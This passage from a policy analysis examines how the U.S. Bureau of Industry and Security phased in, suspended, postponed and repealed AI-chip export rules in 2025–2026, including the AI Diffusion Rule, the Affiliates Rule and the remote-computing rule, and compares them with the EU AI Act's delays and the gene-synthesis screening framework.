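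These tasks call for a longer delay, but a longer delay gives buyers more time to stockpile. BIS can reduce this conflict by restricting new sales immediately and allowing more time for duties that involve existing customers, roughly as it did in November. For products that many harmless buyers need, it could instead allow sales during the delay but cap each buyer's monthly purchases at its average for the previous year. A hospital could then keep replacing its instruments, but no buyer could triple its orders. Someone would have to check the purchase records, though, and new buyers would have none.

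## Postponing, suspending and withdrawing rules

Companies prepare for compliance dates assuming that BIS will keep to them, but since 2025 it often has not. BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply with most of it. It suspended the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, six weeks after it took effect. A year later, BIS postponed that rule's return with less than a week's notice. BIS used different legal methods in these cases, and the method can determine whether a company that ships without a license is obeying the law or breaking a law that BIS has chosen not to enforce.

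### What companies can rely on

An agency can stay a rule until a stated date, announce that it will not enforce the rule, or repeal it by publishing another rule that removes the text from the regulations.

| Method | Is the requirement still law? | What a company can rely on | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal stay | No, until the stay ends | A sale during the stay does not break the suspended rule | Whether the agency will extend the stay |
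| Announcement of non-enforcement | Yes | The agency's word that it will not bring cases for now | Which requirements the announcement covers, and whether later officials will honor it |
| Formal repeal | No | Future sales have to meet only the rules that remain | How the agency will treat sales made before the repeal |

If a company shipped advanced AI chips to a university in Brazil in June 2025 without a license, it violated the AI Diffusion Rule, even though BIS had said it would not enforce the rule. Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. The government could therefore pursue the company until June 2030, about 17 months after President Trump's term ends. The company could argue that it had relied on BIS's announcement, but it would have to pay lawyers to make that argument. If BIS had stayed the rule instead, the shipment would not have violated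 it.

The risk can spread to other companies. BIS's General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to use, store, sell or service an item if they know that someone exported it illegally. A company that repaired the university's servers might therefore have had to ask how the chips got there.

In November 2025, Senator Warren asked GAO whether BIS's announcement was itself a rule. Under the 1996 Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then use a special procedure to reject it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated May 12, concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and that BIS should have submitted it. BIS had told its enforcement staff to disregard the AI Diffusion Rule for every company, so the rule's requirements no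 longer operated in practice, though they were still law. The policy also took away permissions, because companies could no longer count on the license exceptions in the same rule.

The Commerce Department argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, as a first step toward repeal. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet a final decision. But it found that the order to enforcement staff was not provisional, since it was not a draft and did not ask for comments.

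GAO had treated a temporary pause differently in 2024. The Department of Education had said that for 12 months it would not report student borrowers' missed payments to credit bureaus or refer the debts to collectors. Payments stayed due and interest kept accruing, so GAO decided that the department had changed only the timing of penalties and did not have to submit the policy to Congress. By the same reasoning, BIS might have avoided the problem by announcing a pause of fixed length and stating that the license requirements still applied.

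Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) write in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO's decision probably had little practical effect, because GAO can't force BIS to enforce a rule. The decision did add to exporters' confusion, since they now had an official opinion that the AI Diffusion Rule was still law.

### Eighteen months from announcement to repeal

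BIS posted its announcement online on May 13, 2025. The web page said that BIS had "announced" a rescission, but a PDF version dated May 12 said it had "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO that BIS had started the rescission but not completed it, and that the rule would stay in the regulations until BIS finished.

BIS said the AI Diffusion Rule "would have stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status," according to the research company Kharon. It also promised a replacement. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule, "AI Action Plan Implementation", which an earlier government agenda had described as rescinding parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS withdrew the text 15 days later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), but the reason is unclear.

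BIS finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, as part of its remote-computing rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing, and its control on certain chips made abroad with American technology still applies worldwide.

By then the politics had changed. BIS had presented its 2025 announcement as relief for industry, but the repeal came in a rule that added new restrictions. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes that rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions of intense congressional scrutiny.

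BIS could have completed the legal procedure in less than 18 months. ECRA exempts BIS from notice and comment, and BIS stayed the Affiliates Rule within weeks of a trade truce with China. It could have stayed the AI Diffusion Rule with a similar document in May 2025, but to write one, its staff would have had to decide which parts of the older regulations came back into force. BIS issued a press release instead, which let it postpone that decision, and the delay caused problems for one older requirement.

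### How an older requirement fell into doubt

The requirement in doubt was the 2023 one to get a license before supplying advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The confusion arose and ended in four steps:

1. In November 2023, BIS put the requirement in section 744.23 of the regulations, which deals with particular users. It applied to the most powerful chips (3A090.a) and to somewhat weaker ones (3A090.b).
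2. In January 2025, BIS used the AI Diffusion Rule to require a license for the most powerful chips in every foreign country. It moved those chips out of section 744.23 and into the new worldwide requirement in section 742.6. The weaker chips stayed where they were.
3. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It did not put the powerful chips back into section 744.23.
4. On May 31, 2026, BIS told exporters that the requirement for the powerful chips had applied all along.

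A seller might have received an order in September 2025 for 1,000 H100s from the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. Section 744.23 no longer covered the H100, and section 742.6 covered it under a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. The regulations were therefore clearer about weak chips than about powerful ones. A cautious seller would have applied for a license and perhaps waited for months, while a competitor who read the announcement broadly could have shipped the chips at once.

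### Failure to enforce, or settled law

Critics took the May 2026 guidance as an admission that Commerce had failed to enforce its controls. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without saying whether the older requirement still applied, which left a loophole open for more than a year. It notes that orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are located, had surged. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some officials were also concerned that Chinese companies had used overseas subsidiaries to buy Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200.

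Companies had asked whether BIS was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says, "The answer is yes." BIS argued that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy did not cover it. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers also saw the document as more of a clarification than a new restriction, although the Chinese government criticized it.

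Other Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The article put the possible gap at 18 months, but only about 12.5 months passed between the announcement and the guidance.

BIS has the better argument about what the law required, since GAO had just found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in force and a seller therefore needed a license under section 742.6 throughout. FDD's argument is stronger on what exporters could have known. In its guidance, BIS recalled saying that it would not enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements", but GAO described the original instruction as a blanket policy covering the whole rule, including section 742.6.

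Law firms that accepted BIS's legal conclusion still thought the confusion was real. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the way BIS rolled back the AI Diffusion Rule. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* refers to "industry-wide confusion" that could have led companies to break the law by accident.

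The confusion does not prove that BIS intended to let Chinese subsidiaries buy freely. Alongside its May 2025 announcement, BIS warned that companies might need a license to supply chips or cloud services for training Chinese companies' AI models. The surge in Southeast Asian orders is weak evidence that Chinese companies obtained many chips this way, because companies from many countries were building data centers there. BIS could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many license applications it received for sales to these subsidiaries between May 2025 and May 2026, and whether it investigated sellers that had not applied. If applications continued at their earlier rate, most sellers probably understood the requirement.

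The requirement had also become stricter when BIS moved it. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the 2023 version applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" that its customer had a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed place. Section 742.6 imposes strict liability, so an exporter can violate it unknowingly. For example, if a buyer in Singapore hides its Chinese owner behind a shell company, a seller that investigates carefully and finds nothing would have been safe under the 2023 text, but BIS could penalize that seller under section 742.6.

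Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* instead calls the result a "snapback" to the 2023 requirement, and notes that BIS did not say whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent". That leaves a seller unsure how the requirement applies to, for instance, a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese company and a Singaporean one.

### What data centers could go on doing

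If sellers had supplied chips illegally, General Prohibition 10 could have made it illegal for data centers to keep running them. BIS reduced that risk by giving "bona fide operators" open-ended permission covering use, servicing, storage and "disposal".

A data center in Malaysia that had bought 5,000 chips in this way could keep them running and replace broken parts, but could not use this allowance to buy more. BIS did not mention selling the chips to another company, so an operator that wanted to sell them would have had to find out whether this counted as "disposal".

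The allowance did not protect the companies that had sold the chips. BIS directed readers to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, and Greenberg Traurig thought this might mean BIS expected exporters to review their past sales.

FDD wanted Commerce to start taking away Chinese companies' access to any chips they had obtained unlawfully. Otherwise a buyer keeps the benefit of an illegal sale for as long as the chips work. But a data center may have bought its chips in good faith and may also use them to serve customers with no connection to China. BIS would also need help from the Malaysian authorities to remove equipment from a data center there.

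BIS released the guidance on a Sunday, 19 days after GAO's decision. Rosenbaum and Levitt call a weekend release rare. BIS said it was responding to questions from companies, but GAO's decision had challenged the legal basis for the non-enforcement policy, which probably made an answer more urgent.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS puts companies on the Entity List by name, so a listed company could try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. To prevent this, BIS published the Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register on September 30, 2025. The rule automatically extended the list's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Exporters had to add together the stakes of different listed owners and trace ownership through chains of companies.

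For example, if one listed company owns 30% of a chip distributor and another owns 20%, their combined stake is 50% and the restrictions apply to the distributor. If the distributor owns half of a cloud company, the restrictions apply to the cloud company too, even though the two listed companies indirectly own only 25% of it. But if either listed company sells one percentage point of the distributor to an unlisted buyer, the rule no longer covers the distributor or the cloud company.

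An exporter therefore had to do more than search the list for its customer's name. It also had to find out who owned the customer and, if any owners were companies, who owned those companies.

Anonymous sources told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Transport Topics, that career staff had warned Under Secretary Kessler that the rule would be difficult to implement. Another anonymous source, described as familiar with BIS's operations, disputed this and said Bloomberg's account misrepresented the rule's introduction. Neither side has produced a memo or email. The claim is plausible because the rule depended on ownership records that are hard to obtain, but that does not show that anyone warned Kessler.

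Within days, China announced broad limits on American access to rare earth magnets, which are used in products such as electric motors and guided weapons. It cited the Affiliates Rule as part of its justification. In October, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce. The United States committed to suspending the rule as part of that deal, according to International Trade Insights. China was to issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

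The stay began on November 10, 2025. In a single document, BIS removed the rule's changes from the regulations through November 9, 2026, and restored them from November 10, 2026. The rule would therefore return unless BIS acted again.

On Thursday, November 5, 2026, BIS filed a notice extending the suspension of the restrictions to January 10, 2027. They had been due to take effect again on Tuesday, November 10. BIS gave no reason in the notice.

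On November 9, China's Ministry of Commerce extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the ministry described the extension as carrying out what the two countries had agreed in trade talks. China had banned exports of dual-use items to the entities in April 2025, five months before BIS published the Affiliates Rule. During the suspension, Chinese exporters can supply the entities but must still apply for a license.

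### What drove each delay

Trade bargaining is clearly the main reason for suspending the Affiliates Rule. The first suspension was part of a deal, and the two governments extended their suspensions by the same length of time in the same week. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the extension to the truce.

A lack of readiness at BIS is a weaker explanation for the suspension. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce license applications by 245, less than 1% of the number it decided in 2025. That figure probably understates the work the rule would create. BIS usually refuses licenses for listed companies, so many exporters would drop an affected customer without applying, but BIS would still have to answer questions about complicated ownership. Even so, if BIS had needed the year to prepare, it would have had good reason to work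 through the public comments, and it did not consider them in either suspension notice.

Nvidia and other companies objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, and so did partner governments. Both disliked the limits on how many chips each country could receive, so their influence is hard to separate. The partner governments' objections alone are unlikely to explain why BIS stopped enforcing the whole rule, including the control on model weights, because BIS could have answered them by giving those countries a better status.

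Under the new administration, Kessler also replaced countrywide caps on chip exports with confidential conditions for individual cases, as in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of BIS's head during Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that Kessler was right to do so. This approach lets officials ask for something in return for each deal, whereas under a published cap every country can see its allowance in advance. The approach also requires more work from licensing staff.

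A better explanation for the slow repeal may be that BIS was not ready. Bloomberg's sources described a lack of policy direction at BIS, which had lost many of its senior rule writers. Repealing the rule without replacing it would have needed few staff, but BIS had tied the repeal to a new framework. The withdrawal of its first attempt in March 2026 suggests that officials had not settled what the framework should contain.

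### Bargaining with a deadline

One argument for suspending the Affiliates Rule is that BIS gave up a six-week-old rule for a year and, if China kept its side of the deal, American manufacturers got easier access to important materials in return. Some of the Chinese controls covered by the deal dated from 2023, so China was offering more than a return to the situation before the Affiliates Rule.

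A stay suits this kind of bargaining better than a repeal. China knows that the restrictions will return on a stated date unless the United States extends the stay, and BIS doesn't have to write a new rule to restore them. A two-month extension keeps pressure on China, which has to keep cooperating to get the next one. Non-enforcement is a clumsier threat because, although BIS can end it with another announcement, companies may then argue about what the law required in the meantime.

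The same events also gave China evidence that retaliation works. BIS suspended the rule soon after China threatened the supply of rare earth magnets, so China has a reason to respond the same way to the next control it dislikes. By January 2027, unlisted affiliates of listed companies will have had 14 months to buy goods that the rule would have restricted.

Repeated postponements also give exporters a reason to put off preparing. Suppose a distributor can set up ownership checks for $200,000 if it starts six months early, or for $300,000 if it has to rush. Waiting costs less on average if the chance of the rule taking effect on time is below two-thirds, because two-thirds of $300,000 is $200,000. After May 2025 and November 2026, a distributor might well put the chance lower than that. If many companies wait and the rule then takes effect, they will all need help from BIS at once.

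This calculation understates the risk of waiting. BIS put the remote-computing rule into effect only four days after announcing it. The May 2026 guidance also left sellers exposed if they had assumed that non-enforcement covered every sale. Exporters of advanced chips have to trace their customers' owners anyway because of the headquarters requirement, so money spent on tracing is not wasted if the Affiliates Rule never returns. A company that sells ordinary industrial parts has less reason to spend that money early. Little direct evidence exists of how either group has responded.

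BIS could keep its bargaining power and still help companies plan if it promised to announce any further extension at least 60 days before a stay ended. This would require longer stays. For the stay ending January 10, 2027, the deadline for that notice would have been November 11, 2026, two days after BIS published the extension.

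## Checking whether a phase-in made a rule workable

A compliance period is worthwhile only if the agency and the companies use it to get ready. Five questions about the day companies first had to obey the rule help check whether they did.

1. Had the agency published guidance that answered the main questions about the rule?
2. Could the agency decide the expected license applications within its own time limits?
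3. Had most of the affected companies set up the checks they needed?
4. Had buyers kept to their usual purchases instead of rushing to beat the deadline?
5. Was the rule still in force?

Anyone can answer the questions about guidance and legal force from public documents. Answering the others requires figures that BIS and companies mostly do not publish, such as processing times for each control and monthly sales to each country. If the agency drops a rule before the deadline, nobody learns whether its officers could have handled the applications.

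Answering yes to all five questions would not prove that the delay made the rule workable. A chip seller that already traced its customers' owners would have been ready without any delay. The table therefore includes both phased rules and rules that took effect at once, so that the two can be compared.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Affiliates Rule | Biotechnology rule | Remote-computing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
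| Time to comply | Four months for most duties | Almost none | One day | Three days for new sales, 90 more for existing data centers |
| Guidance ready? | Partly | Only what came with the rule | Only what came with the rule | Only what came with the rule for sales; too early for data centers |
| Applications handled? | Never tested | Barely tested | Not known | Too early |
| Checks set up? | Not known | Unlikely | Not known | Too early |
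| No rush to buy? | Not known | Little chance to rush at first, but a long one during the suspension | Little chance to rush | Little chance for chips; too early for rented computing |
| Still in force? | No | No, suspended after six weeks | Yes | Yes for sales; too early for data centers |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the only one of the four with a general compliance period, and BIS abandoned it two days before that period ended. The largest American attempt to phase in AI controls therefore provides almost no evidence on whether phasing works. BIS did not explain until May 31, 2026, more than a year after the deadline, which older license requirement remained in force (Hogan Lovells, *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, 2026).

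The Affiliates Rule was in force for about 42 days, less than the 62 days BIS took on average to decide an application in 2025. Many companies that applied on the first day would probably still have been waiting when BIS suspended the rule. In Zheng's survey, 85% of companies expected a severe or moderate effect on their business if the rule returned. That figure doesn't show how many were unprepared, because a company with perfect ownership checks could still lose customers.

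The Biden administration issued both the AI Diffusion Rule and the biotechnology rule in its last week, but only the biotechnology rule is still in force. The new administration could drop the AI Diffusion Rule before any company had complied with most of it. Dropping the biotechnology rule would have meant relaxing a control that already limited sales to China. Nvidia and partner governments also opposed the AI Diffusion Rule but had little reason to fight a control on cytometers. Still, an outgoing administration that sets a compliance date after it leaves office makes its rule easier for the next administration to abandon.

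### Guidance on a 132-page rule

The remote-computing rule runs to 132 pages, and companies had from Monday to Thursday to read it before its limits on new sales took effect. Johnson reported that companies with "pending or ongoing chip sales" had 90 days to get licenses, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule gives the 90 days only to data centers already providing large amounts of computing to covered Chinese and other customers. A seller who relied on the news report could have shipped chips illegally in December.

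Operators have harder questions, such as how the 90-day duty fits with the exemption for recommendation systems, which Morrison Foerster describes as uncertain. Suppose a data center's only large Chinese customer is an online shop that uses most of its rented chips to recommend products and the rest to train a language model. The operator has to decide whether to count all the chips, some of them or none. It also has to count chips inside servers that another company built abroad, because having only a small share of American content doesn't exempt a foreign-made product from the rule.

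BIS named the director of its AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division as the contact for technical questions, so companies know whom to ask. But they have fewer chances to discuss those questions with BIS. According to Zheng, BIS has reportedly stopped most meetings of its technical advisory committees since 2025, and it postponed the annual conference at which it explains new rules. About half of the 21 companies that answered the survey complained of unclear policy interpretations. That is a small number of companies, but even a few confused data-center operators could matter if they control a lot of chips.

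### A 90-day deadline and a 62-day license

A cloud company in Malaysia might have been renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese internet company since 2025. Those chips total about 31.7 million TPP, well above the threshold of 12 million. To continue, the cloud company needs a license by February 17, 2027, which is 90 days after the rule took effect. If BIS takes 62 days to process the application, the company has to apply by December 17, 2026, only 28 days after the rule took effect.

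The latest safe filing date depends heavily on which processing time the company expects.

| Days BIS takes | Where the figure comes from | Latest filing date | Days after the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Time limit when all departments agree | January 9, 2027 | 51 |
| 62 | Average for all applications, 2025 | December 17, 2026 | 28 |
| 77 | Average for China, 2022 | December 2, 2026 | 13 |
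| 90 | Legal limit with every appeal | November 19, 2026 | 0 |
| 210 | Median among CSIS's respondents with main markets including China | July 22, 2026 | 120 days before it took effect |

The 62-day average covers all kinds of goods, so it is a poor guide for this company. The 210-day median is more relevant, but the applications behind it were mostly for selling goods rather than for keeping a data center's customers. BIS has promised to review the new kind of application case by case, and nobody knows yet how long that will take.

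The company also needs time before it applies. BIS estimates that its standard application takes 29.7 minutes to fill in, but finding out who owns the customers takes far longer. An operator that started eight weeks of ownership checks on November 19 would finish on January 14, leaving BIS 34 days, which is too short even for an undisputed application that uses the full 39 days. The operator could apply sooner for the customers it already knows and add the rest later, but BIS would be less likely to decide the later applications in time.

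Operators that apply promptly could still miss the deadline because of BIS's queue. In a hypothetical case, six officers can each decide three of these applications a week. If 150 operators apply on December 17, the officers need a little over eight weeks and finish just before the deadline. If 200 apply, the officers need about eleven weeks and finish in early March, too late for the operators at the back of the queue.

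The rule's preamble contains no extension for applications still pending on February 17 and does not explain what "future export restrictions" an operator without a license would face. Elsewhere in the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatens to put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or impose a temporary export ban on them. An operator whose application is pending would therefore have to either stop serving the customer or continue without a license and hope that BIS treated the delay as the agency's fault.

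BIS could instead let operators continue for up to 180 days after they apply, as it did for chip designers in its January 2025 rule. An operator that applied on February 17 could continue until August 16, 2027. That would cover most cases at BIS's average speed, but not one that took 210 days.

The extra time would also help the customers BIS wants to restrict. In another 180 days, a Chinese company renting 32,500 H100s could perform roughly 2 × 10^26 more operations. BIS could limit this gain by letting operators continue service only if they applied by an early date, such as December 17, and only at the level they provided before the rule.

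### Evidence of buying ahead

Sales figures from earlier controls show that Chinese companies hurry to buy chips they expect to lose access to. It is harder to tell from these figures how much of the buying a deadline causes, because demand for AI chips was already rising fast.

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 of Nvidia's A800 chips for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion worth of chips for 2024. They ordered so many partly because they feared new American controls. When BIS made the license requirement for the A800 immediate that October, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel up to $5 billion of orders for the following year. The buyers had ordered early, but BIS acted before Nvidia could make and deliver a large part of their orders.

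Nvidia's accounts for 2025 allow a rough estimate of what a 90-day delay would have let through. On April 9 that year, the government told Nvidia that, effective immediately, it needed a license to sell the H20, a chip it had designed for China. Nvidia told investors that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter. It said the requirement had stopped another $2.5 billion of shipments in the quarter's last 18 days and would cost it about $8 billion in the next quarter.

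If the government had allowed 90 days, Nvidia could have shipped the $2.5 billion in the first 18 days and about $6.3 billion in the next 72, nearly $9 billion in total. At the pace of the ten weeks before April 9, it would have shipped about $5.8 billion. The $3 billion difference might include some rushed buying, but also growth in demand after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular AI model that January. Nvidia also had a reason to stress its losses, since it was arguing against the control. Even without any rush, the delay would have let billions of dollars' worth of chips reach the buyers the government wanted to stop.

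Figures for chipmaking machines are more ambiguous. The Dutch government published a license requirement for some of ASML's machines in June 2023, and ASML could still ship many of them until the end of that year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter to 46% in the third. This looks like stockpiling, but ASML said it was mostly filling orders from 2022 and earlier that it had been too busy to fill sooner. The share was still 49% in the first quarter of 2024, after the deadline. If buyers had only been rushing to beat the deadline, the share would have fallen, so ASML's explanation is probably at least partly right. Chinese factories could also have been stocking up on machines they expected governments to restrict later.

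The report in The Information gave buyers only a few days' public warning of the November 2026 rule, too little time to obtain many chips in a tight market. A Chinese customer already renting from a foreign data center has until February, and BIS will not be able to tell from customs records whether it uses more computing power in the meantime. BIS could find out by asking every operator that applies for a license how much computing power it has provided to covered customers each month since October. If those customers' use rose sharply in December and January, the 90-day phase-in weakened the rule.

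### The EU AI Act and gene-synthesis screening

Governments have had similar trouble setting dates for rules outside export control. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, education and policing. Companies were supposed to meet most of these duties from August 2, 2026. They needed technical standards with detailed instructions for complying, but Europe's standards bodies missed their original April 2025 target for producing them.

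In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to start the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems only after it had confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with final dates in case they never were. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the start by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for systems in eight listed areas, and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The requirement that companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system still took effect on August 2, 2026.

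The European Union changed its deadline by law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, the changes aim to help companies comply while keeping the act's main provisions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the act takes full effect. European companies therefore know which duties apply now and have new dates for the others. American exporters, by contrast, spent 18 months with an AI Diffusion Rule that was still law but that BIS had promised not to enforce.

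Extra time does not make a badly designed duty easier to follow. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the European Union only gave itself more time. She objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the core duties in the eight areas have not changed. If she is right, companies will have better instructions in December 2027 but face the same difficulties.

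The delay also creates a problem similar to stockpiling. The original act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company can therefore gain by releasing a hiring system a month before the deadline. The European Union can still change its rules for systems already in use in Europe, while BIS has little power over a chip once it is in China.

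The American framework for gene-synthesis screening had its phase-in cut short. Screening means that a company selling custom DNA checks whether an ordered sequence could be dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the framework in April 2024. Scientists with federal grants would have to buy DNA only from suppliers that followed it, as a condition of their funding.

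The office phased in the easier duties first. Suppliers were to check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, from April 26, 2025, and sequences as short as 50 nucleotides from October 2026. Short sequences are harder to screen because harmless organisms often share them with dangerous ones, so suppliers needed better software to avoid many false alarms. The largest suppliers already screened orders voluntarily, so the framework was more likely to be workable at the first date than a control that was new to every company.

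On May 5, 2025, nine days after the first compliance date, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed the August 3 deadline. It is unclear whether it has since issued a replacement, so the move to 50 nucleotides planned for October 2026 cannot be counted as a requirement that took effect. The technical schedule was sensible, but suppliers that had invested in screening short sequences no longer knew whether their customers would need that screening. As with the AI Diffusion Rule, the main compliance date came after a change of administration.

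### Longer periods, immediate effect or proof of readiness

Companies usually ask for more time. When the AI Diffusion Rule came out, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government was rushing a major change without meaningful industry input. In Europe, Airbus, ASML and dozens of other companies asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the AI Act and got a 16-month delay for most high-risk systems.

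The November rule offers a reasonable argument for longer compliance periods, since some data centers could do everything promptly and still not get a license in 90 days. But a longer period would solve that problem only if BIS used it to decide applications. If BIS left difficult cases undecided for 210 days, even a 180-day deadline would be too short. The AI Diffusion Rule is weak evidence for longer periods because companies never got as far as complying with it, and another two months would not have removed their objections to country limits.

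Exporters also argue that delays do little harm to security because buyers have other suppliers. In Zheng's survey, 82% of companies said their pending licenses covered items with comparable alternatives from non-American suppliers. Where that is true, a few more months of American sales give buyers little they could not get elsewhere. However, the companies themselves judged what was comparable. The argument is weakest for the most advanced AI chips, because the Chinese companies that ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips evidently did not think domestic chips were good enough.

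Those who want rules to take effect immediately worry about what buyers will do during a delay. BIS raised this concern when it defended its October 2022 chip controls. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the remote-computing rule as an end to loopholes that China had exploited "for years," but he did not mention that existing data centers could keep serving Chinese customers for another 90 days.

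The A800 and H20 cases are good evidence for immediate limits on chip sales. The Affiliates Rule shows that a rule can take effect immediately and still not last. BIS gave exporters almost no time to trace owners, then suspended the rule for reasons that had little to do with their complaints. A slower start might have produced better ownership checks, but China could still have retaliated, and its negotiators would have had more time to press for a withdrawal before the rule began. The biotechnology rule shows only that BIS can start a control overnight and keep it in force. Without figures on licenses and sales, nobody outside BIS can tell whether that control worked well.

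The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act is the clearest example of tying a deadline to readiness. A similar export control rule might require existing data centers to comply 90 days after BIS had published answers to the main questions and shown that it could decide most applications within 60 days. If BIS took longer to do this, the companies' deadline would move back too.

The main objection is that the buyer would then benefit whenever the agency was slow. Officials who wanted to avoid a dispute with China could also keep a rule from taking effect by never declaring BIS ready. BIS would have trouble proving it was ready, since it has no long-term workforce plan and has not published how many hours each kind of application takes. The European lawmakers avoided an open-ended wait by setting fixed dates, but if the standards are late again, they will have to choose between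 another postponement and duties that companies do not know how to meet.

BIS could apply the readiness condition only to existing services and keep immediate limits on new chips. A data center that had applied on time could then continue at its old level until BIS decided on its application, but no later than a fixed final date. This would not have helped with the AI Diffusion Rule, which was dropped for political reasons, and would have helped little with the Affiliates Rule, whose dates depend on trade talks. It suits the November 2026 rule much better, and BIS could still adopt it before February 17 without first proposing it for comment.
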